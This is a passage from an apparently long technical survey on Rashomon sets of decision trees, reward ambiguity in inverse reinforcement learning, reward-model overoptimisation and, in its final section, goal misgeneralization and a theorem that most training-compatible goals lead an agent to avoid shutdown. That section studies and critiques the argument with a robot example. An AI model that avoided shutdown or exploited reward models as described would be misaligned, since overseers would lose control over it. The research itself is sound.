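|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 3.5 minutes | 21,000 |
| FICO credit | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| COMPAS rearrest | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| Coffee house coupons | 3,816 | 15 | 82 seconds | 12 million |
| Monk2 (a small puzzle dataset) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
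| Expensive restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | 440 million |

The run time depends more on the work of ruling out other trees than on the length of the list. The FICO data took 83 times as long as Monk2, although its list was more than 1,000 times shorter.

Xin and colleagues gave ordinary methods about the same amount of time. On the COMPAS data, a random forest found only about 200 of the 265,000 good trees. Bayesian sampling of trees, which is meant to explore many plausible models, found fewer than one on average. Marx and colleagues got a similar result with linear models.

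The list contains more trees than different rules. For example, it includes both the tree that splits on "coin?" and then "right?" and the tree that splits on them in the reverse order, although the two give the same answers. These duplicates affect measures such as the conflict ratio that Frohnapfel and colleagues proposed. If 70% of the listed trees would reject an applicant, many of them may be rearrangements of one another, so an auditor may prefer to count each pattern of predictions once.

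### The effect of the tolerance and the penalty

The COMPAS data have 265,000 good trees with a penalty of 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%. Lowering the penalty to 0.005 and raising the tolerance to 15% increases the number to about 10¹², nearly four million times as many.

We can see why by counting how many useless leaves fit under the limit. If the best score is 0.30, a tolerance of 10% leaves 0.03 to spare, enough for three leaves that correct no mistakes at a penalty of 0.01 each. With a tolerance of 15% and a penalty of 0.005, there is room for nine, ignoring that a lower penalty also lowers the best score. Each extra leaf can come from many questions at many places in the tree, so the number of possible trees multiplies. TreeFARMS leaves out splits that give both sides the same label, but it includes splits that change the answer for only a handful of people.

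The tolerance is also stricter on easy problems because it is a percentage of the best score. If the best score is 0.06, a tolerance of 15% leaves only 0.009, less than the 0.01 penalty for one leaf. An extra leaf must then correct some mistakes for the tree to stay in the set. This may partly explain why the voting records have a single good tree. Noise raises the best score and so widens the margin, in addition to its other effects on the size of the set. Differences between datasets at the same percentage therefore partly reflect how the tolerance is defined.

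With a penalty of 0.01, a leaf in the COMPAS data must correct about 69 mistakes to offset the penalty, and with 0.005 it must correct about 35. A penalty of 0.01 is therefore too high for an analyst who thinks that a rule about 40 people is worth having.

### Faster programs in 2025 and 2026

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance set in advance, and a bad guess yields either a few trees or billions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* avoids the guess by producing trees in order, starting with the best. A user can stop after any number of trees and know that no better one is missing. Suppose the best two left subtrees under some question score 0.10 and 0.40, and the best two right subtrees score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best must replace one side with its second-best subtree, which gives 0.42 or 0.50, so the program returns the 0.42 tree and keeps the 0.50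 tree in a queue. It works out further subtrees only when it needs them.

SORTeD also handles the last two levels of questions by counting. If 300 people own a home and 120 of them are over 30, the program can subtract to find that 180 homeowners are 30 or under, without rereading the records. In tests on 30 datasets, it was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used up to ten times less memory.

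Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up the guarantee of a complete list for speed. After each possible question, their program PRAXIS quickly builds one reasonable tree on each side and adds up the scores. If the total is over the limit, it drops the question. This total is a score that actual trees achieve, whereas the bound in TreeFARMS is a score that no tree can beat. Suppose the limit is 26 mistakes, and the quick trees make 14 on the left and 13 on the right. PRAXIS may drop the question, even if a better left subtree with 12 mistakes would bring the total to 25. Every tree it returns is within the limit, but some good trees may be missing.

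These are run times from their tests, with a penalty of 0.02, a tolerance of 3% and at most five questions in a row.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
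| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

SORTeD was slower than TreeFARMS on the taxi and diabetes data, possibly because it identifies each subproblem by the questions that lead to it. This saves memory but can repeat work when different questions lead to the same people.

PRAXIS found at least 98% of the good trees on average on every dataset where an exact program could check it, but nobody can check it on the Higgs data. The missing trees are also unlikely to be a random sample of the good trees, because PRAXIS misses a tree when its quick method does badly on some part of the data. The missing trees hardly matter for an average over the set, but they could matter for ambiguity, because one of them may be the only tree that would reverse a particular person's result.

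All three programs require yes-or-no features, so an analyst first has to turn age into questions such as "under 26?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) works with the numbers directly. Moving a threshold on age from 40 to 38 changes the path only of people aged 39 and 40. If there are eight of them, the best possible score changes by at most eight mistakes. Suppose the limit is 75, with each leaf's penalty counted in mistakes, and the best tree that starts with the threshold at 40 scores 85. A threshold that moves eight people can't score below 77, so the program skips it, but one that moves 12 people might reach 73, so the program has to test it.

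On a bicycle rental dataset with 279 possible thresholds, ArborEnum produced the exact list in 23 minutes, while SORTeD took 24 hours. On a credit dataset with about 175,000 thresholds, exact listing did not finish within 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory. An approximate version took about a minute, but no complete list exists to compare it with. Where comparison was possible, the two more careful approximate versions found at least 94.5% of the trees on average. In the worst case, raising the tolerance from 3% to 3.75% recovered the missing trees in under six minutes in total, while the exact list took more than 27 hours.

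ArborEnum can also start with few thresholds and add more over time. As it added them, the number of people with conflicting predictions kept rising after the important features had usually appeared. Lists of trees based on a few hand-picked thresholds therefore tend to understate predictive multiplicity.

### Four conditions, and models that don't meet them

Listing is feasible for small trees because they meet four conditions:

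1. The language is finite. Yes-or-no questions and a limit on depth allow only so many trees.
2. Testing a tree is cheap, since the program only has to count mistakes.
3. A partial tree gives a bound on every tree that grows from it, so one test can discard billions.
4. Every leaf costs something. With a limit of 0.264 and a penalty of 0.01, no tree with more than 26 leaves can qualify.

The first condition hides some disagreements between rules when the features are numbers. A program treats all thresholds between two neighbouring values in the data as one, because they give the same answers on every training case. For the six numbered cards, all the thresholds above 4 and up to 6 become a single entry, even though the version space contains rules that disagree about the 5. So a complete list covers every way of sorting the training cases, but not every answer for a new case.

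A *generalised additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each variable, such as one curve for age and another for income. Its weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many good models and no list. But with a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the good weights lie in a simple region. Near the best weights *w\**, the loss is approximately

$$L(w)\approx L^*+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}A\,(w-w^*),$$

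where the matrix *A* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The weights with a loss within ε of the lowest therefore fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around *w\**. With a single weight, a tolerance of 0.01 and a curvature of 8, the weight can move by 0.05 either way. With a curvature of 0.5, it can move by 0.2. Heile and colleagues mention a method that Chudi Zhong and others published in 2023, which samples models from around the best weights. The ellipsoid covers one choice of variables at a time, and another choice needs its own.

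*Scoring systems* give whole-number points for facts about a person and add them up. They can form a finite language, but if each of 43 facts can score between −5 and 5, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ways to assign the points. Pruning is also harder than with trees, where a mistake in a finished leaf is permanent. In a scoring system, points for one more fact can reverse any prediction, so a partial model is a poor guide to the models built from it. Programs such as FasterRisk, from 2022, instead use *beam search*, which adds one variable at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial models at each step. This is fast, but it can drop a partial model that would have led to one of the best, so the resulting collection of good models may be incomplete.

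Ordinary neural networks fail the first and third conditions, so researchers have to sample them instead of listing them all. Whether anyone could list a trained agent's goals depends partly on whether those goals can meet similar conditions.

### Choosing from the list

Vidal and Ferry (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the question for developers is now which accurate model to choose, rather than which model is the most accurate. With a complete list of good trees, a program can apply almost any further requirement by checking the trees one by one. A court could ask for trees in which more prior offences never lower the predicted risk, a *monotonicity* requirement. A doctor could reject every tree that relies on a measurement she distrusts. The SORTeD experiments took the ten million best trees for one dataset and measured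 how much the share of actual positives each tree detects differs between two groups. The results showed which tree was fairest by this measure at each level of accuracy.

People can't read millions of trees. At one per second, reading the 265,000 COMPAS trees would take three days, and reading the Monk2 trees would take more than three years. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool that groups thousands of good trees by the order of their questions. Users can filter the trees by accuracy, robustness, simplicity and the features they use, and open several side by side. The tool helps people who already have some idea of what they want, but someone still has to choose when all the trees look reasonable.

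A list of good trees for one objective can also be used to find good trees for another. *Balanced accuracy* gives each class equal weight, however rare, so it suits data in which most cases have the same label. In one dataset, the tree with the best ordinary score was a single leaf that gave every case the same label, while the best tree for balanced accuracy had six leaves. Xin and colleagues proved that a long enough list for ordinary accuracy contains every good tree for balanced accuracy. If the larger class makes up 70% of the data, a tree's ordinary score is at most 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times its balanced score, so every tree with a balanced score of up to 0.20 is on the list of trees with an ordinary score of up to 0.28.

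They proved a similar result for deleted data. If a share *r* of the cases is removed and the best score on the full data is *S*, the best tree for the remaining cases is on the original list as long as the tolerance is at least 2*r*/*S*. With a best score of 0.25, removing 1% of the cases requires a tolerance of 8%. An analyst who doubts some of the records can rescore the listed trees without them instead of starting a new search.

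### Risks of holding and releasing the set

In a list as long as ten million trees, some will happen to treat two groups almost equally on the data at hand. A tree chosen for its fairness should therefore be tested on people whose records weren't used to choose it. An institution could also search the list for a tree that suits its own interests, such as one that rejects a particular kind of applicant, and then defend it by pointing to its accuracy.

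*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* found that releasing many trees can expose information about the people in the training data. Published trees often show how many cases reached each leaf and how many of those had each outcome. For example, one tree might show that four of the ten borrowers over 60 defaulted, and another that three of the nine borrowers over 61 did. Subtracting the second tree's counts from the first's reveals that the only 61-year-old defaulted.

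This conflicts with the interests of people who want to contest a decision, since an applicant can't learn that most good models would have approved the loan unless someone discloses something about those models. A bank could keep the trees private and report only how many would approve each applicant. That reveals much less than publishing the trees, but someone who submits many made-up applications could still learn where the trees' predictions change.

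## Reward functions that explain the same behaviour, from 2000

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function an agent is maximising from its behaviour. Each candidate reward function is a hypothesis that has to fit that behaviour, just as a loan model has to fit its data. Researchers have used the method to study animals, and engineers use it to teach robots tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Rewards are real numbers, so no program can list every reward function that fits, the way TreeFARMS lists small trees. But if the environment has a finite number of states, a set of linear inequalities describes exactly which reward functions fit.

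### Why zero reward always fits

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They assumed that the observer sees the agent's policy, which is optimal, and knows how each action moves the agent between states. They found that infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. One of them is always the function that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy equally good.

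The *feasible reward set* contains all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. Write *R* for the list of rewards, one per state. For an action *a*, the table *Pₐ* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and *P_π* is the same table for the agent's policy π. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward shrinks in value for each step of delay. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give to Ng and Russell's theorem, *R* is in the set exactly when every action *a* satisfies

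$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0.$$

The part (*I* − γ*P_π*)⁻¹*R* is the value of each state, the total discounted reward the agent collects from there if it follows its policy. So in every state, the agent's own action must lead to a next state that is, on average, at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three squares and can step left or right. A step into a wall leaves it where it is. It always steps right, so it ends up on the right-hand square and stays there. With γ = 0.5, and rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ from left to right, the theorem reduces to two conditions:

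$$r_3\ge r_2,\qquad r_2+r_3\ge 2r_1.$$

The rewards (0, 0, 1) meet both conditions, but so do (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 0). A robot rewarded only on the right-hand square, one rewarded equally on the middle and right-hand squares, and one rewarded on the left-hand square but more on the right-hand one would all walk right.

### What a new environment can reveal

Amin and Singh separated two kinds of ambiguity, one of which, *representational* ambiguity, survives every possible experiment. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number only changes the units, and adding the same amount to every state gives the agent extra reward that it can't influence. So the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh proved that, for rewards that depend only on the state, no other changes preserve behaviour in every environment. They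 also accept that no experiment can rule out constant rewards, since an agent with constant rewards may behave in any way. They therefore require a method to recover the reward, up to these changes, only if the agent's rewards are not constant.

The claim about background income assumes that the task never ends. Suppose a game stops when the agent reaches an exit worth 5, and γ is 0.9. Adding 1 to the reward for every step makes staying inside forever worth 10, so the agent no longer leaves.

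*Experimental* ambiguity disappears in the right environment. In the corridor, a wall between the middle and right-hand squares would distinguish the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A robot that starts on the left would have no reason to move under (0, 0, 1), but would walk to the middle under (0, 1, 1).

Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze, where an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may also value a square *y* that it passes on the way. In other mazes, it goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the agent still chooses *x* when *x* is ten steps away and *y* is four, then *y* must be worth between 21% and 26% of *x*, because seven extra steps reduce a reward to 21% of its value and six reduce it to 26%.

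An experimenter who can design any environment needs few of them to infer an agent's reward function. Amin and Singh first let the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time. They find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The odds at which it switches give the state's value. With 100 states and values accurate to 1%, this takes about 21 environments, because one environment can test many states at once.

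Although experimenters can't change the rules for how an agent moves, they may be able to move the walls of a maze. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze misestimated the reward of some square by more than 5. Amin and Singh's method instead chooses each new maze to rule out as much as possible of the remaining volume of feasible rewards, however the agent behaves. They proved that this greedy strategy needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

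### When harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

Often nobody needs the exact reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, without ever recovering that reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a general test. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) what we want to compute from it, such as the best policy for a robot. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂,

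$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The test depends on the use as well as on the data. One change that passes it in every environment is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It applies to rewards that depend on the move from a state *s* to the next state *s′* by an action *a*. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, its potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

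Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 10 and every other room has 0, with γ = 0.9. Entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 10. Discounted by one step, that 10 is worth 9, so the visit brings no net gain. The same cancellation happens on every route, so the best policy stays the same.

The rewards no longer cancel if the discount factor changes. An agent with γ = 0.5 discounts the penalty for leaving to 5, so it gains 4 from each visit and may walk in and out of the kitchen indefinitely.

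Skalse and colleagues also describe a change to the reward function that doesn't affect behaviour unless the environment changes. Suppose pulling a lever gives a treat half the time and a shock half the time. One reward function gives the treat +10 and the shock −10, and another gives the reverse. Both average 0, so they lead to the same behaviour. If someone repairs the lever so that it always gives a treat, an agent with the first function pulls it and an agent with the second avoids it. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution* because it moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average constant. It also allows any reward for moves that can't happen in the original environment, and some of those moves may be possible in a new one.

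According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work aimed to imitate optimal behaviour in the environments that produced the data. The lever's two reward functions serve that purpose equally well. The difference between them matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred reward elsewhere, or to know what the agent wants.

### Assumptions about the agent

Zero reward fits only because the observer assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal. A common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, where the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), and β measures how consistently the agent favours higher-value actions. An agent with zero reward would then pick every action equally often, so a clear preference rules out zero reward. Choice frequencies also show how strong a preference is. With β = 1 and two actions, choosing one 73% of the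 time means that its value is 1 higher than the other's.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that each run has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ng and Russell instead chose the reward under which the agent's action beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. Both rules are biases in Mitchell's sense, because they select among rewards that explain optimal behaviour equally well.

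A wrong assumption about the agent can therefore produce a wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people don't discount the future at a steady rate and often avoid or seek risk, while most methods assume they are neutral to risk. Learning the person's decision rule from the same data doesn't solve this. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions always remain, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises its negative.

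### Coin or right end

Suppose an agent plays a game whose levels each have a coin at the right-hand end. Its reward is

$$R=w_1\times\text{coin}+w_2\times\text{right end},$$

where each feature is 1 if the run includes it and 0 if not. A person demonstrates the game by walking to the right and taking the coin, when they could have stayed put and had neither. Rescaling doesn't matter, so the question is only which direction the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) points in, out of a full circle.

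Each demonstration shows that *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0, which is true for half of all directions of the weight vector. The weights (1, 0), which reward only the coin, fit as well as (0, 1), which reward only reaching the right end. So do (−4, 5), which penalise the coin but reward the right end slightly more. A thousand more levels of the same kind would not rule out any more weights, because each would give the same inequality.

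Suppose the coin is now on the left, and the person compares a run that takes the coin with one that reaches the right end. If they prefer the coin, *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂, and the range falls to 90°. Some of the remaining weights give the right end a negative value. The person then says whether reaching the right end alone is better than doing neither. "Yes" means *w*₂ ≥ 0, and either answer reduces the range to 45°.

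After a "yes", the remaining weights differ only in how much they value the coin relative to reaching the right end. For example, if one run has an even chance of getting the coin and another is sure to reach the right end, weights near one edge of the range give the first run a higher score, and weights near the other edge give the second a higher score. More questions can narrow the range further, but they can't reveal a reason that the formula leaves out, such as a wish to finish the level quickly.

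### Choosing the next question

*Volume removal* chooses the question whose least helpful answer rules out the most weights. Write *W* for the weights that still fit, and *W*(*q*, *a*) for those that would remain if question *q* received answer *a*. The method asks the question that achieves

$$\max_q\min_a\big[\mathrm{Vol}(W)-\mathrm{Vol}(W(q,a))\big].$$

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to learn how people want a car to drive from their choices between pairs of simulated drives. The candidate questions for the coin game compare as follows when 180° of directions are left and all are equally likely.

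| Question | Directions left, by answer | Removed at worst | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and right end, or neither? | 180° or 0° | 0° | 0 bits |
| Right end alone, or neither? | 135° or 45° | 45° | 0.81 bits |
| Coin alone, or right end alone? | 90° or 90° | 90° | 1 bit |

Like structural query by committee, practical versions of volume removal allow for wrong answers by lowering the probability of conflicting weights instead of deleting them. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that volume removal can then favour a useless question. If the two runs being compared are identical, every set of weights predicts each answer with probability one half. Either answer then halves the probability of every set of weights, which counts as removing half the volume. But the relative probabilities stay the same, so the answer provides no information. The expected information gain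 of this question is zero.

Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to calculate such volumes. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues instead trained a committee of networks to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer. Each network based its prediction on the total reward it gave to the moments in each clip. The researchers showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Yet on some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. The 1997 guarantee for query by committee doesn't apply to this or other committees of trained networks.

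A question can also be about a feature instead of a pair of runs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright, but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or whether the person was too busy with the cup to control it. Their program looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, then asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions did.

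The signal would not detect the coin problem, because every demonstration includes both the coin and the right end. Neither feature varies, so the program would infer that the person cares about both.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

People can also correct a robot's run, or stop it partway. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared these four kinds of feedback. If the person never makes a mistake, each kind shows that one run is at least as good as another. With Φ⁺ for the discounted feature totals of the better run and Φ⁻ for those of the worse one, the weights must satisfy

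$$w\cdot(\Phi^{+}-\Phi^{-})\ge 0.$$

In one small grid world, with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of reward weights consistent with the feedback, followed by comparisons, then corrections and stops. One demonstration ranks the chosen run above every alternative from the same starting point, while one piece of any other kind of feedback adds a single inequality.

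With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set and demonstrations fell to third place, behind corrections. A demonstration never ranks two poor runs against each other. For example, when the coin is on the left and the demonstrator has time to reach only one end, they always go left. This shows that the coin is worth at least as much as the right end and at least as much as nothing. Combined with the earlier demonstrations, this one leaves a 90° range of directions, however often the demonstrator repeats it. Comparisons can also rank the right end against nothing, which cuts the range to 45°.

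Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback of every kind from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. In levels where the coin is always at the right end, any two runs differ by the same amount in both features, so adding 1 to *w*₁ and subtracting 1 from *w*₂ changes no comparison between runs. The two reward functions can be told apart only in a level that separates the features.

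Their program first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then the feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, holding out ten of the 50 layouts of each kind. Rewards learned this way produced perfect behaviour on the held-out layouts of the first kind and nearly perfect behaviour on those of the second. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback gave clearly worse results. In the second kind, which contained lava, random comparisons did worse than stops. Two random runs seldom differ in whether they touch lava, whereas people stop a run just before it touches lava.

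These tests assume a teacher who already knows the true reward and always answers correctly. They show how little feedback can be enough, but not how to find the right questions when nobody can write the reward down.

### Reward models that agree until a system optimises them

Developers of language models often can't write the reward down, so they train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either method searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any in its training data.

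Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied this search in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained reward models on the same preferences, changing only the random seeds. The models did about equally well on held-out comparisons but gave very different scores to the answers the search produced. A language model that learned to score higher on one reward model did not necessarily score higher on another.

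In the coin game, for example, a reward model with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) give the same score to every run in the original levels. If the coin moves to the left, an agent that maximises the first model's score takes the coin and never goes right, so the second model gives it 0. One remedy is to use the lower of the two scores. A run that reaches only the coin or only the right end then gets 0, and a run that reaches both gets 1. This cautious rule keeps the agent close to behaviour that every model scores highly.

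Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem. The best ones combined models that had different seeds for both their initial training on general text and their later training on preferences. Even these didn't eliminate the problem, because all the reward models shared some errors. In one task, for example, they all favoured answers in the form of lists. Similarly, if both models in the coin game had learned the weights (1, 0), the lower of their scores would still reward taking the coin and ignoring the right end.

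Comparisons between answers to one question don't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, so two models can have very different levels. This is harmless when a model is used alone, but it matters when developers combine models by taking the lowest score. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 102 and 101, the models rank the answers differently, but the lower score always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. Developers therefore need to put the models on a common scale first.

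Yu and colleagues' 2025 survey still describes inferring a reward from demonstrations as inherently ambiguous, a problem usually handled by adding assumptions. It also covers the newer practice of using language models instead of people to supply the preferences. This makes comparisons cheap, but the reward models may share the errors of the language model that made the comparisons.

The guarantees of Amin and Singh and of Larian and colleagues hold for small worlds where the states or features are known and the agent or teacher makes no mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave continuous tasks and noisy human feedback to future work. Guarantees for language models would have to cover at least noisy feedback, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

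## Goals compatible with training: definitions and counting arguments, from 2022

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer has to infer the reward from an agent's behaviour. AI safety researchers face a different problem, in which developers know the reward they used to train an agent, but not whether the agent now pursues that reward or something else that matched it throughout training.

### Two definitions of a fitting goal

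*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines goals by behaviour alone, without requiring the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. A model's behaviour in some setting is *consistent with a goal* if we can view the model as performing a task and it performs that task well. *Train goals* are consistent with the model's behaviour in training, and *test goals* with its behaviour in a new setting.

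For example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each one, the computer asks the user for the two unknown values and then gives the answer. Two goals fit these dialogues: "ask for every unknown value, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was before answering, which fits only the second goal.

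This is *goal misgeneralization*, because Gopher had the skills for the intended task but its behaviour fitted a different one. A model that gets stuck or acts at random in the new setting doesn't count, since its behaviour fits no goal. "Performs well" has no exact threshold, so the set of train goals resembles a Rashomon set with an unspecified tolerance.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a stricter definition. They assume a finite number of states and treat a goal θ as a list of rewards, one for each state. Write *S*_train for the states that the agent visited in training, and *aₛ* for the action that the trained agent takes in state *s*. The *training-compatible goal set* is then

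$$G_T=\{\theta : a_s \text{ is the best action in } s \text{ under } \theta, \text{ for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}\}.$$

The set of goals compatible with training is a version space. Each hypothesis is a list of rewards, each visited state is an input, and the agent's action in that state is its label. In CoinRun, a video game whose training levels all had a coin at the far end, the set contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end.

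Unlike the feasible reward set, the training-compatible set places no requirement on actions in unvisited states, so it is at least as large. The labels also come from the agent, not its developers. If the agent kept making the same mistake in training, a goal fits only if it makes that mistake the best action.

### Why most of these goals avoid shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar asked what an agent with a training-compatible goal would do in an unfamiliar situation where it could shut itself down. They adapted a 2022 theorem by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that compares goals formed by rearranging the same rewards among different states.

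Suppose a robot is in a building it never visited in training. It can switch itself off, or go through a one-way door into a hallway with nine rooms and stay in any of them for good. Under one possible goal, being off is worth 10, each room is worth 1 per step and the hallway is worth nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The robot collects the reward for being off only once, so switching off is worth 10. A room gives a reward of 1 at every step from the second step on, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the robot switches itself off.

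Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the fourth room makes that room worth 90 and switching off worth 1, so the robot goes to the room. This changes only the rewards of unvisited places, so the new goal appears to fit the training record as well as the old one. The reward of 10 could equally go to any of the other eight rooms, giving a family of ten goals, only one of which leads to shutdown.

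The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Count the *recurrent states*, which are states that the agent can keep returning to, among those it can reach from the new situation. Keep only those where the expected number of visits, after discounting, can exceed one. Call their number *n*.
2. If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, its reward must be higher than the reward of each of these *n* states, because a single visit to it beats more than one visit to any of them.
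3. Swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states. The agent can now collect the higher reward more than once, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
4. The *n* possible swaps give *n* different goals, and no two goals that favour shutdown lead to the same swapped goal.

So in each family of rearranged rewards, at least *n* goals lead to avoiding shutdown for every one that leads to it, which makes their share at least *n*/(*n* + 1). That is at least 90% with nine suitable rooms and 99% with 99. With a discount factor of 0.5 or less, the discounted visits to a room in this building add up to at most one, so *n* is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

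This share is a minimum, and the true figure can be far higher. For example, if each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the robot switches itself off under fewer than one goal in a billion, because being off has to be worth at least nine times as much as the best room.

### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list these simplifying assumptions, and ask for research on how likely they are to hold:

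- The agent learns a goal in training, which they treat as a reward function.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state that it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards matters because it means that staying on never lowers the robot's total reward. If being off and every room had a reward of −1, the robot would get a total of −1 by switching off and −9 by staying in a room. Rearranging these rewards changes nothing because they are all equal, so the robot would always switch itself off.

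The proof also seems to need a condition that the list leaves out. Krakovna and Kramar argue that swapped goals stay in the set because the swap doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training. But by their definition, the agent's training actions must also be better than the alternatives it never tried. Suppose the door to the new building stood open throughout training, and the robot's usual behaviour was worth 20. Under the original goal, the building is worth at most 10, so ignoring it was right. After the swap, one room is worth 90, and a robot with that goal would have gone in, so the swapped goal doesn't fit the training record. Swapped goals are sure to stay in the set only if no action available in training led to the new states, whereas the last assumption on the list rules out travel from the new states to the training states.

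The conclusion depends most on the random draw. The theorem counts goals, and the count becomes a probability only if the rearranged goals are equally likely. This fails if the network treats similar places alike. For example, if it can't tell the nine rooms apart, it must give them all the same reward. The rewards 10 and 1 can then go to "off" and "room" in only two ways, one of which leads to shutdown, so the 90% becomes 50%.

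Allowing a separate reward for every state is equivalent to using Mitchell's learner without a bias. Training then gives no information about the reward of a state the agent couldn't have reached. Real networks apply what they learn to new inputs, so their goals probably don't consist of an independent reward for each state.

### How the weights change the answer

Of the seven rules that accept a yellow coin on the right and reject a red gem on the left, one is "coins", whatever their place and colour. Its probability depends heavily on how a rule is drawn from the seven. If all seven are equally likely, the probability is 1/7, or 14%.

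A learner might instead prefer simple rules and halve a rule's weight for each attribute it requires. Each of the three rules with one requirement then has a weight of 1/2, each of the three with two has 1/4, and the one with three has 1/8. The total is 19/8, so "coins" has a probability of 4/19, or about 21%. A third learner might give equal probability to the rule having one, two or three requirements, then divide each share evenly among the rules with that number.

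| Weights | Probability of "coins" | Probability that a red coin on the right is a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every rule | 14% | 43% |
| Halved for each requirement | 21% | 53% |
| Equal for each number of requirements | 11% | 33% |

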